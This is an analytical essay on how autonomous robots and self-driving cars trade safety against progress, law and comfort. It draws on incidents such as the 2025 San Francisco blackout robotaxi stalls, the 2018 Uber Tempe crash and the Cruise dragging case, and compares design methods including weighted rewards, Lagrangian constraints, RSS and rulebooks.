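The robot can also swing from side to side. It takes time to respond to a push from one wall, and by then it may have gone too far towards the other. Koren and Borenstein derived that, with a push that falls with the square of the distance, a robot travels steadily along a corridor only if the cube of the corridor's width exceeds an amount proportional to the robot's speed and to its delay in responding. Doubling the speed therefore requires about 26 per cent more width. CARMEL adjusted smoothly where a wall jutted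 out in a wide corridor, but in a narrow one the same bump set it swinging until it crashed.

Most researchers at the time used simulations or very slow robots, which hid the swinging. Koren and Borenstein abandoned the method and developed another that drove the same hardware smoothly. Their evidence is unusually clear because the rules were hand-written and the behaviour can be predicted mathematically. It doesn't carry over directly to a policy trained on the return from a whole trip, because such a policy can learn to move sideways now to make progress later, whereas a potential field responds only to the forces at the robot's present position.

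Learned drivers can average opposing actions in a different way. Suppose a network learns to imitate recorded drivers, and training minimises the squared difference between its steering and theirs. A box lies in the middle of a wide lane. Half the drivers steered left, recorded as −1, and half steered right, recorded as +1. If the network outputs a, its average error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

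The error is smallest at a = 0, so the network steers straight at the box, which no driver did. At the van, if half the drivers wait and half pull out at 4 metres per second, the average is to pull out at 2 metres per second, which keeps the car on the wrong side of the line twice as long. Planners that propose several complete paths and then follow one, as *EvaDrive* does, avoid this averaging. The arithmetic is certain, but without the software's records an observer can't tell whether a car hit a box because of averaging or because its cameras missed the box.

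### When every path looks unsafe

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that stop in crowds. A typical planner predicts where each person will walk, rejects every path that might lead to a collision, and takes the best one left. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rejects every path forward, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Suppose 20 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of stepping into a path. The probability that the path stays clear is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. A planner that requires 99 per cent rejects this path and probably every other. Trautman and Krause concluded that the problem has little to do with the predictions for each person or their uncertainty. A robot 60 centimetres wide could know exactly where everyone would walk in its absence and still find only 40-centimetre gaps. People get through such crowds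 because others make room. A planner that treats pedestrians as obstacles that never react to it ignores this, so its conflict between safety and progress comes partly from its own predictions.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studied cooperation between people and robots. Relying on cooperation is risky because people may not make room. This matters little at walking pace in a corridor, but it matters a great deal on a two-lane road, where an oncoming driver may not notice a car edging out from behind a van.

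Stopping is also unsafe when a stationary vehicle causes harm, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In uncertain cases, a car may also request a remote assistant's confirmation that it can go, then wait for the answer.

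Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble at dark signals. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, the answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

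According to the filing, cars needed outside help in 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total overstates the number of stops caused by dark signals, because some had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must refer to stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

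Even so, the cars did harm. Fortune (2025) described some that stopped in the middle of an intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them. According to SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 hearing, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026).

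A check that makes sense for one car can stop much of a fleet. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered the hearing. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose all 70 assistants serve 400 cars in the dark area, and each request takes a minute. If a car can drive for ten minutes between requests, the assistants receive fewer than 40 requests a minute and can keep up. If it can drive for only four minutes, they fall behind. They answer 70 requests a minute, and each answer allows four minutes of driving, so at most 70 × 4 = 280 cars can move at once, and the other 120 stand still. If the growing jam then makes each request take two minutes, only 140 cars can move, and the other 260 stand still for more than seven minutes at a time.

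Each car's own choice still looks reasonable, because a short wait does its passenger little harm and a mistake at a dark junction could kill someone. But the wait does much more harm to other people, including the patient in the ambulance, and the cars' software seems to have given that harm little or no weight. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

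Waymo's trouble during the blackout has other possible explanations. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it was a failure of operational management, not software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. With enough remote staff, caution and traffic flow would hardly have conflicted that evening. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing the jam could depend on which car moved first. He suspected that the software treated each car as independent. He also speculated that mobile networks had failed or that the cars had rejected the remote staff's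 advice, but in a later filing Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a car in such an area no longer needs to ask for help at a dark traffic light. This eliminates the queue of requests, along with the human check on whether the car should go. To judge how much that check mattered, an outsider would need to know how often assistants had told a car not to go, which Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include.

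Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 am on 23 November 2026, ahead of storms, after its cars had held up traffic during floods the week before. Stopping service kept the cars from blocking junctions, but it also meant they carried no passengers.

### Holding back an alarm

Developers have to decide which alarms a car should ignore. The rule given earlier was to brake when p, the probability of a real obstacle, is above F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a false stop and M the harm of a missed obstacle. It follows from comparing two expected costs. If the car brakes, the stop is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it carries on, the expected cost is pM. Braking is better when

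pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to the rule.

With M at 999 and F at 1, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. If a designer decides that a false stop is ten times as bad as the example assumes, F becomes 10 and the threshold rises to 10/1009, or about 1 per cent. The car then no longer brakes for shapes with a 0.5 per cent probability of being real obstacles, although 500 of every 100,000 such shapes are real.

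A human supervisor who catches a share h of the obstacles that the software ignores reduces the expected harm of ignoring one to M(1 − h). If h is 0.9, the threshold again rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if the supervisor is looking at a phone, h is close to zero, and the 1 per cent threshold is about ten times too high.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated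 unknown objects as stationary, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

The software concluded 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to respond to an emergency with "action suppression", a one-second period in which the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had been concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

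When the second was over, the software could slow the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car could not avoid a crash within those limits, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash, according to the NTSB's final report. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres per hour.

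Action suppression makes the car wait to see whether an alarm lasts before acting on it. Suppose an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, and nine out of ten false alarms vanish within a second. If the alarm is still there after a second, the chance that it is real rises to about 9 per cent. But at 72 kilometres per hour, the car travels 20 metres during that second. Braking gently while the software checks would slow the car somewhat.

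The limits on braking probably mattered more than the one-second delay, though the delay drew much of the attention. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* points out that hard braking in the last second could have softened the impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at roughly 71 kilometres per hour. Immediate full braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 31 kilometres per hour. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing only the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 58, compared with the actual 63.

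To stop in time within those limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would have reached her. By then, the sensors had been detecting her for three and a half seconds. These rough calculations suggest that the failure to predict her path was a larger fault than the suppressed alarm.

A trade-off between false stops and missed obstacles also doesn't explain why the car wouldn't brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. By then p is close to 1, so the expected harm from a false stop is close to zero. The rule makes sense only if the engineers distrusted the software's conclusion and relied on the operator instead. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that the car would brake to soften an impact.

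Press reports at the time went further than the official findings. Streetsblog (2018) repeated a claim by two anonymous sources at Uber that the company had made the braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also repeated a journalist's explanation that cautious software makes the ride less comfortable, and that Uber wanted to carry paying passengers by the end of the year. That explanation is plausible, but Uber gave the NTSB a different reason, which was false alarms. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. The board also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, for rarely checking on the remaining one, and for a poor safety culture.

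The opposite error is braking hard for something that isn't there, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The complaints don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. They also don't show that Tesla had set a threshold too low. A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled almost 12,000 cars for false braking and traced the fault to a loss of communication between two computer chips, which a different balance between F and M would not have fixed.

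NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued in 2024, tests for both failing to brake and braking needlessly. A new car has to brake by itself in time to avoid a vehicle ahead or a dummy pedestrian, including in the dark. It also has to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without adding more than a quarter of g, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to any braking by the driver. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by making the car brake at everything or hardly at all.

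However, the two tests for false braking cover only two scenes. A car that brakes for a shadow once in 10,000 kilometres could pass both, and so could a car that does it ten times as often. The rule also doesn't specify how many false stops are acceptable to prevent one missed pedestrian. The manufacturer can still choose any threshold that passes all the tests.

### The right rule in the wrong situation

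On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres underneath it.

After a minor collision, pulling over is usually sensible, because a car left in a lane blocks other people and may cause another crash. In the recall report it filed the following month, Cruise explained that its software had wrongly registered a side impact, and that its response was to move the car out of traffic. When a person is under the car, the safe action is to stay still. Cyprus Mail reports that regulators withdrew Cruise's permit and that the company eventually ceased operations.

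The Cruise car's software had not registered that the woman was under the car, so it never weighed her safety against traffic flow. With a correct description of the scene, every success condition that matters would have favoured staying put, including the law and the passenger's interest. The car's rule of moving out of traffic could have helped during the San Francisco blackout, when cars that stayed put got in the way of ambulances and fire engines. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definitions should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop, and the two cases show why it is hard to write one that fits every scene.

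Waymo's trouble with school buses may have a similar cause. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stop near such a bus and then drive around the front of it. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles over several such incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations even after Waymo updated its software. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

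Driving round a stopped vehicle, such as a delivery van, is often right. The car in Atlanta may have misapplied that rule by treating the bus as an ordinary obstruction, or its perception may have failed, so that it lost sight of the lights and the stop arm as it moved. The video fits both explanations. Austin police have also complained about robotaxis that crossed double solid lines, failed to recognise funeral processions and entered closed areas, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the American magazine *Fast Company*. In all these cases, the correct behaviour depends on why the vehicles are stopped or slow, not just on whether there is room to pass.

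The problem was still unsolved on freeways in late 2026. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June because some had driven into closed ramps and construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

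On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. CBS News reports that the department considered the cars an imminent hazard, and that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and earlier corrections. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states. It said the incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company calling the episodes largely isolated.

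Overtaking slow vehicles is a good rule on an open freeway, but a driver who recognises a police traffic break knows that the police are slowing traffic deliberately. The incident on Interstate 280 therefore looks like the school-bus cases, though neither the department's statement nor Waymo's explains why the software tried to pass.

### Conflict or fault?

How engineers can correct a behaviour depends on whether they wrote it or a network learned it. They can delete a written rule in an afternoon, although they still have to find out what else depended on it. Correcting a learned behaviour usually requires new training, which may also change other behaviours. Readers often can't tell from public accounts whether a behaviour was written or learned.

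| Behaviour | Written or learned | How the cause is known |
|---|---|---|
| CARMEL turns away from doors and swings in corridors | Written | Mathematics and repeatable runs |
| Waymo cars wait for confirmation at dark signals | A written procedure, but how a car comes to be unsure is not public | Waymo's own account |
| Uber's car holds back its brakes | Written | Recorded data and Uber's statements to the NTSB |
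| Uber's software keeps reclassifying a pedestrian | Probably learned | Recorded data show the changes but not the reason for them |
| Cruise's car pulls over after a collision | Probably written, triggered by a wrong classification | Cruise's recall report |
| Waymo cars pass school buses and police | Not public | Only inferred from what the cars did |

It helps to ask of each case whether the two success conditions would still have conflicted if the software had classified the scene correctly. For the Cruise car, they would not have. With an early, correct prediction, Uber's car could have braked gently several seconds ahead, so safety and comfort would hardly have conflicted. Uber's decision to suppress alarms was still a real trade-off, because its engineers had to choose a rule for software they knew made mistakes. At the dark signals in San Francisco, the software generally did recognise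 the situation, but checking a decision conflicted with keeping the road clear. A larger staff would have eased that conflict.

Hindsight can make a trade-off look more reckless than it was, because investigations start from the one alarm that was real. Suppose a rule like Uber's prevents a thousand needless emergency stops before it delays a necessary one. The official report would describe only the delayed stop in detail, but the engineers had seen only false alarms when they wrote the rule. This doesn't excuse them if they could have foreseen the danger, and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is easy to foresee. But to judge the rule fairly, we have to consider the number of false alarms as well as the death.

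Hindsight can also lead designers to fix the wrong problem. A designer who concludes that Cruise's car gave traffic flow more weight than safety might double the weight on safety. But if the software still registered a side impact, it would still rate pulling over as the safe choice, and the car would drag the pedestrian just as far. Cruise's software needed to detect a person under the car before it moved. Hazard analysis is meant to identify such requirements before anyone is hurt.

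## How can designers decide which condition gives way?

A car can accurately perceive the van, the solid line and the oncoming traffic and still have to choose between crossing the line and waiting. Designers can settle such a conflict in four main ways, and each requires a different decision from them.

| Method | What the designer specifies | Behind the van, the car | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
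| Weights | How much delay offsets a second across the line | crosses if the expected wait is long enough | The same exchange rate applies where it makes no sense |
| Constraints | A limit, such as a crash rate or a minimum gap | passes if it can stay within the limit | No available action meets the limit |
| Priority order | Which condition outranks which | waits indefinitely or crosses at once, depending on the order | A tiny gain on a high condition outweighs everything below it |
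| Open trade-off | A range of weights and who may choose from it | does what the chosen weights favour | Somebody chooses weights that harm other people |

### Weights on a common scale

When the conditions are measured in different units, changing a unit changes the trade-off between them unless the weights are adjusted to match. Suppose a team measures progress by speed in metres per second and comfort by braking in metres per second squared, and gives each a weight of 1. If somebody later switches the speeds to kilometres per hour but keeps the same weights, every progress score becomes 3.6 times as large, and the car will accept 3.6 times as much discomfort for the same gain in speed.

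Dividing each score by its largest possible value removes the units, but the designer still has to pick that value. A speed of 10 metres per second scores 0.71 if the maximum is 14 (about the limit in a town) and 0.33 if the maximum is 30 (a motorway). Choosing the motorway figure therefore more than halves the effective weight on progress. *Balancing Progress and Safety* sets its weights according to each condition's level in a hierarchy. This makes the designer's intention easier to see, but the method still adds the scores, so enough progress can offset a loss on a more important condition.

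Fixed weights also set the same trade-off between conditions on every street. With the earlier weights of 5 on the law and 1 on progress, crossing the line was worthwhile if the van would stay for more than 30 seconds. The car does respond to some differences between streets, since children near the van would lower the expected safety score for pulling out. But 30 seconds of delay still count the same when an ambulance is stuck behind the car. The designer can add a condition for holding up emergency vehicles or raise the weight on progress when one is near, but either way she has to anticipate the ambulance.

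Fixed weights are therefore a reasonable choice for a shuttle that drives one route with the same things at stake on every trip, but less suitable for a taxi that serves a whole city. Retuning the weights also can't make the car creep out from behind the van if creeping is one of the options that a weighted sum can't select under any weights.

### A limit on collisions

A designer who doesn't know how many points a crash should cost may still know how many crashes she would accept. Let P(π) be the expected progress of a policy π over 1,000 trips, C(π) its expected number of collisions on those trips, and d the most she will accept. The task is then to

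maximise P(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A common way to train for this is to combine the two parts in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = P(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative, and it works as the price of a collision in points of progress. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first changes the policy to increase L at the current price, and then it changes the price:

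new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d))

Here η sets how quickly the penalty weight changes. Suppose the limit is 1 collision per 1,000 simulated trips, η is 10, and the weight is 50. If the car has 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, it is 4 over the limit, so the weight rises to 90. If collisions then fall to 3, the weight still rises, to 110. If they fall to 0.5, the weight drops to 105. When training settles, either the collision rate equals the limit or the weight is zero because the car would meet the limit without the penalty.

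At each step the policy still maximises a weighted sum, with λ as the weight on collisions, but the designer no longer has to guess λ. If λ settles at 105, allowing 0.1 more collisions per 1,000 trips would gain about 10.5 points of progress. If that seems like a lot of progress for the added risk, or very little, she has a reason to reconsider the limit.

However, this method has the same blind spot. If no value of λ makes creeping past the van the best option, λ may rise and fall while the car alternates between rushing past and staying put.

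The penalty weight on collisions is also hard to set when collisions are rare. Suppose the limit is one collision per million trips, and each round of training covers 10,000 trips. Even a car exactly at the limit will have no collision in about 99 rounds out of 100. The weight falls gradually during those rounds and jumps after a collision, so for most of training it is a poor measure of how dangerous the car is. Designers can train on near misses instead, but they then need evidence that fewer near misses mean fewer collisions.

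If no policy meets the limit, C(π) − d is positive after every round and λ rises without end. Progress then counts for almost nothing, so the algorithm in effect minimises collisions alone. The safest policy it finds may be one that never leaves the depot, and even that may not meet a limit of zero, because other drivers can hit a parked car. Capping λ keeps the numbers manageable, but once λ reaches the cap, the designer is back to using a fixed weight. If λ keeps climbing, that is at least a sign that she has to relax the limit, improve the car or restrict where it drives.

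### Rules the car can check on the spot

A collision rate describes thousands of trips, so the car can't observe its own while it is behind the van, but it can measure the gap to an oncoming vehicle. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They wanted a minimum standard that every self-driving car would have to satisfy and that others could verify.

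RSS works largely through rules on distance. A simplified calculation shows the idea for a car that follows another at the same speed v. The driver in front brakes at B, and the car behind takes t seconds to react and then brakes less hard, at b. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

At 50 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of half a second, the gap is about 19 metres if the car ahead brakes at B = 8 metres per second squared and the following car at b = 4. If the designer limits the braking the following car needs to 3 metres per second squared, for comfort, the gap grows to 27 metres and other drivers are more likely to pull into it. The designer therefore trades comfort against progress when she chooses her braking assumptions, even though she hasn't set a weight on either.

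The same is true in the opposite lane. If passing the van takes six seconds, an oncoming car covers 83 metres in that time at 50 kilometres per hour and 133 metres at 80. If the designer assumes that drivers may speed, the self-driving car has to detect much more empty road before it pulls out, and behind a large van it may never detect enough.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. It argues that the boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The RSS proposal claims that there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports part of this claim with a formal proof, written with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the model avoids longitudinal collisions, meaning those between cars ahead of and behind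 one another. But the proof applies to a real road only if the model's assumptions hold there. A wet road may make the assumed braking impossible, and the sensors may miss the oncoming car.

Distance rules determine which actions are acceptable, but not which one to take. *DriveFoundry*, which Xiaomi's car division published in November 2026, describes a system that checks manoeuvres and chooses between them in separate stages. A network proposes several manoeuvres, a rule-based check removes any that break a hard constraint, however much progress they would make, and the system takes the remaining one with the highest score.

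A filter like this can only remove options. *DriveFoundry* divides the value a decision loses into the part lost because the best allowed action was never proposed and the part lost because the system didn't pick the best proposal available. If the network proposes only rushing past the van and waiting, and the check removes rushing, the car waits, even if the system would have scored creeping higher. In simulation, the larger of Xiaomi's models had fewer close encounters and left the road less often than a rival, Alpamayo 2 Super, but it made less progress and had a lower overall score. The two models differ in size and many other ways, so the filter may not be the cause.

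The selection step also needs at least one manoeuvre that passes the check. If none does, the car needs a fallback, which is usually to stop. But stopping can also be a failure, as it was for the robot in the crowd and the robotaxis at dark traffic lights.

### Ranking the conditions

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a system built on a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. The system has "no concept of infeasibility", so if every option is terrible, it picks the least terrible one.

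Each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. Censi and colleagues want this measure to be useful even when the car has to break the rule. A function that gives 1 for any speeding doesn't distinguish a second above the limit from an hour, so they prefer to count the time spent speeding. For hitting people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car following that rule would brake hard even when a crash was certain, which Uber's test car did not do.

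The car then uses the rulebook to compare whole drives. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that y violates less than x does, there is some higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does. If the designer ranks all the rules one above another, which is a total order, the car compares two drives on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. A partial order leaves some pairs of rules unranked, so it may leave some pairs of drives unranked too.

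One of their examples is close to the van scene. A vehicle blocks the lane, and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked? | Leaves the lane? | Too close to the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind | yes | no | yes |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | no | no | yes |
| c: go round | no | yes | no |
| d: go round by a longer way | no | yes | no |

Censi and colleagues rank blockage highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in the middle, unranked against each other. Path a is the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. This order doesn't determine whether b or c is better. If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, b wins, and if she ranks clearance higher, c wins. Censi and colleagues confirmed both results with the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe. It planned a path close to the stationary vehicle when lane keeping ranked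 above clearance, and one across the lane boundary when the order was reversed.

On the narrow road with the solid line, the car cannot squeeze past the van inside its lane, so its behaviour depends on whether the line outranks blockage. If it does, the car waits until the van leaves, the same result that the strict reading of French law gave in the case of the broken-down car. If blockage outranks the line and every second of delay counts as blockage, the car crosses as soon as it safely can, even if the van's driver is already climbing back in. Neither ranking makes the car wait a while and then cross, as human drivers ordinarily do.

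The designer can get that behaviour by changing how violations are measured, without reordering the rules. Suppose the blockage rule counts only delay beyond 60 seconds and outranks the rule against crossing the line. The car can then wait a minute for the van to leave without violating any rule, but after that it should cross when the road is clear. The designer still has to choose a number, as she would with weights, but people can discuss 60 seconds more easily than a law weight of 10.

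Rulebooks can also become large. Censi and colleagues write that nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200, in a dozen or so priority groups. They prove that a designer can add detail in three ways without reversing any strict preference already in place: by ranking two unranked rules, by merging two rules of equal rank (for example, with a weighted sum), or by adding a new rule at the bottom. Adding a new rule near the top isn't one of these operations, and it could overturn earlier decisions.

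### How much better is better?

A strict order causes the same trouble with clearance as with crash risk, because even a trivial difference in the higher-ranked condition decides what the car does. Suppose clearance outranks progress and the target is one metre. Passing the van at 99 centimetres violates the clearance rule by one centimetre, and waiting well back doesn't violate it at all, so the car waits. Censi and colleagues avoid this by ranking blockage above clearance, but then the car will squeeze past with almost no room rather than stay stuck.

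The difficulty is worse for a policy that learns, because noise in its estimates makes even actions with equal crash risk look different. Designers therefore treat two actions as equally good when their estimates differ by less than a set tolerance.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) gives each condition its own learner and filters the actions in order of priority. The safety learner keeps the actions that are safe enough, the next learner chooses among those, and so on. If the car can't satisfy every condition, the more important ones take precedence. Each learner passes the next only a list of acceptable actions, so hand-written rules can replace any learner.

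They warn that "good enough" is hard to define. Setting a fixed minimum for each condition can produce an arbitrarily bad policy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the car may take any action as long as the estimated crash risk from then on stays below 1 per cent. This estimate leaves out earlier risks and is based on the car driving as safely as possible after the action. If the car takes an action with a 0.5 per cent crash risk every second, each action is acceptable, but the chance of a crash over 200 seconds is about 63 per cent.

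Li and Czarnecki instead accept any action whose estimated return is within a tolerance of the best available one. This guarantees a limit on the total loss, but the limit can be weak because small losses at each step add up. If the tolerance is 0.01 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total loss can be as large as 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. In their example of a safety reward, a collision scores −1, so the guarantee wouldn't exclude a policy that is almost certain to crash. A real policy may lose far less than the limit allows.

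### Priorities inside the learning algorithm

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) built an order of priority into both training and driving. They cite the same danger, that a negligible gain in clearance could outweigh a lot of progress and leave the car standing still. Their method, Pr-IQN, ranks five conditions: safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), risk (not coming too close to other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort.

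For each action, the network estimates a range of possible returns on every condition. On safety, for example, it estimates how the action would turn out in an unlucky, a typical and a lucky case. It needs the whole range because rushing past the van may usually go well but occasionally go terribly, and an average would not show that.

For each condition, the algorithm puts the estimates on a common scale, then builds an ideal by taking the best value that any action offers in the unlucky case, the typical case and so on. It scores each action by its average shortfall from this ideal. If two actions' shortfalls differ by no more than a tolerance, the algorithm treats them as equal on that condition.

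It then works down the order. Suppose that on safety, waiting falls short by 0, creeping by 0.1 and rushing by 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.2, waiting and creeping count as equal. Rushing is eliminated, and no lower condition can bring it back. The other two actions are compared on risk and then on lane keeping. At least one action remains at every level. If several are left at the end, the car picks one at random.

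When the car is behind the van, creeping forward means crossing the line, so creeping would probably score more than 0.2 below waiting on lane keeping. The car would then wait, because progress ranks below lane keeping. The tolerance prevents trivial differences from deciding what the car does, but the designer still has to get the order right.

Pr-IQN also uses the surviving actions during training. This kind of learning algorithm estimates an action's return by adding the next reward to its estimate of later rewards, assuming a good choice at the next step. If progress were estimated separately from the other conditions, that choice would be to rush as soon as the car could. Pr-IQN instead bases each condition's estimate on a next action that has survived the comparisons, so the progress estimate for waiting doesn't include the benefits of a rush that the car will never make.

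Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method at simulated intersections without traffic lights, with layouts not used in training. They compared it with IQN, a standard algorithm that also estimates ranges of returns but learns from a weighted sum. They also tested an ensemble version of IQN with as many output branches as Pr-IQN, to check whether the extra capacity explains any gain. The figures are percentages of test drives in the densest traffic.

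| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 43.4 | 53.8 | 2.6 |
| Ensemble IQN, weighted sum | 49.8 | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 3.2 |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2, no priorities in training | 61.2 | 33.5 | 1.3 |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 0.7 |

Pr-IQN raised the success rate by 20 percentage points over IQN, and its results varied much less between runs. But more than a third of its drives still ended in a collision, even though safety ranked first. Ranking safety first makes the car prefer the action that seems safest, which doesn't help much if the estimates are wrong or if earlier choices have left only dangerous actions.

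The tolerance mattered a great deal. At 0.4, Pr-IQN was barely better than IQN and worse than the ensemble. The researchers report results only for 0.2 and 0.4, so it isn't clear how much tighter the tolerance could get before the car stopped moving. The tolerance is also hard to interpret because the common scale measures differences in standard deviations. A designer can't translate 0.2 into a number of crashes she would accept.

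Using the priorities only to choose actions, and not in training, produced slightly fewer collisions than the full method at all three traffic densities (13.6 per cent against 17.5 in the lightest traffic). The same is true when cars that left the road are also counted. In the densest traffic, about 4 per cent of cars trained without the priorities neither arrived, crashed nor left the road, presumably because they ran out of time, compared with 0.3 per cent for the full method. Training with priorities may therefore have helped mainly by getting hesitant cars to finish, though with a few more crashes.

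With three training runs for each version, these differences are small enough to be chance. The gain over IQN is much larger and probably real for these intersections, but IQN used only one set of weights, taken from *Balancing Progress and Safety*. The translation experiments with gradient methods showed how much a careful search over weights can change such a comparison. It would also help to know how Pr-IQN performs outside simulation and with longer orders, the second of which the researchers name as future work.

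In the densest traffic, a partial order that ranked neither risk nor lane keeping above the other did about as well as the total order, with 64.2 per cent of drives reaching the goal. The designer may therefore not have needed to decide which of these two conditions came first.

### Leaving the trade-off open

A designer can also postpone choosing the weights until after training by making them an input to the policy, as GIGAFLOW does. Whoever controls that input then decides the trade-off.

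*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) uses this method to let passengers choose a driving style. A passenger sets four weights, for speed, comfort, fuel efficiency and aggressiveness, and can change them during the drive. She cannot change a fifth, core reward, which favours progress along the route and penalises collisions, leaving the road or the lane, and speeding. In simulation, a higher weight on speed made the car faster, and a higher weight on comfort made it slower and smoother. Surmann and colleagues report that the car still avoided collisions and completed its routes as the style changed, although their simulation ignored traffic lights.

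The core reward protects other people less than a limit would. The passenger can't reduce the penalty for leaving the lane, but if she puts all her weight on speed, the car loses more points by waiting behind the van, so the penalty does less to keep it in its lane.

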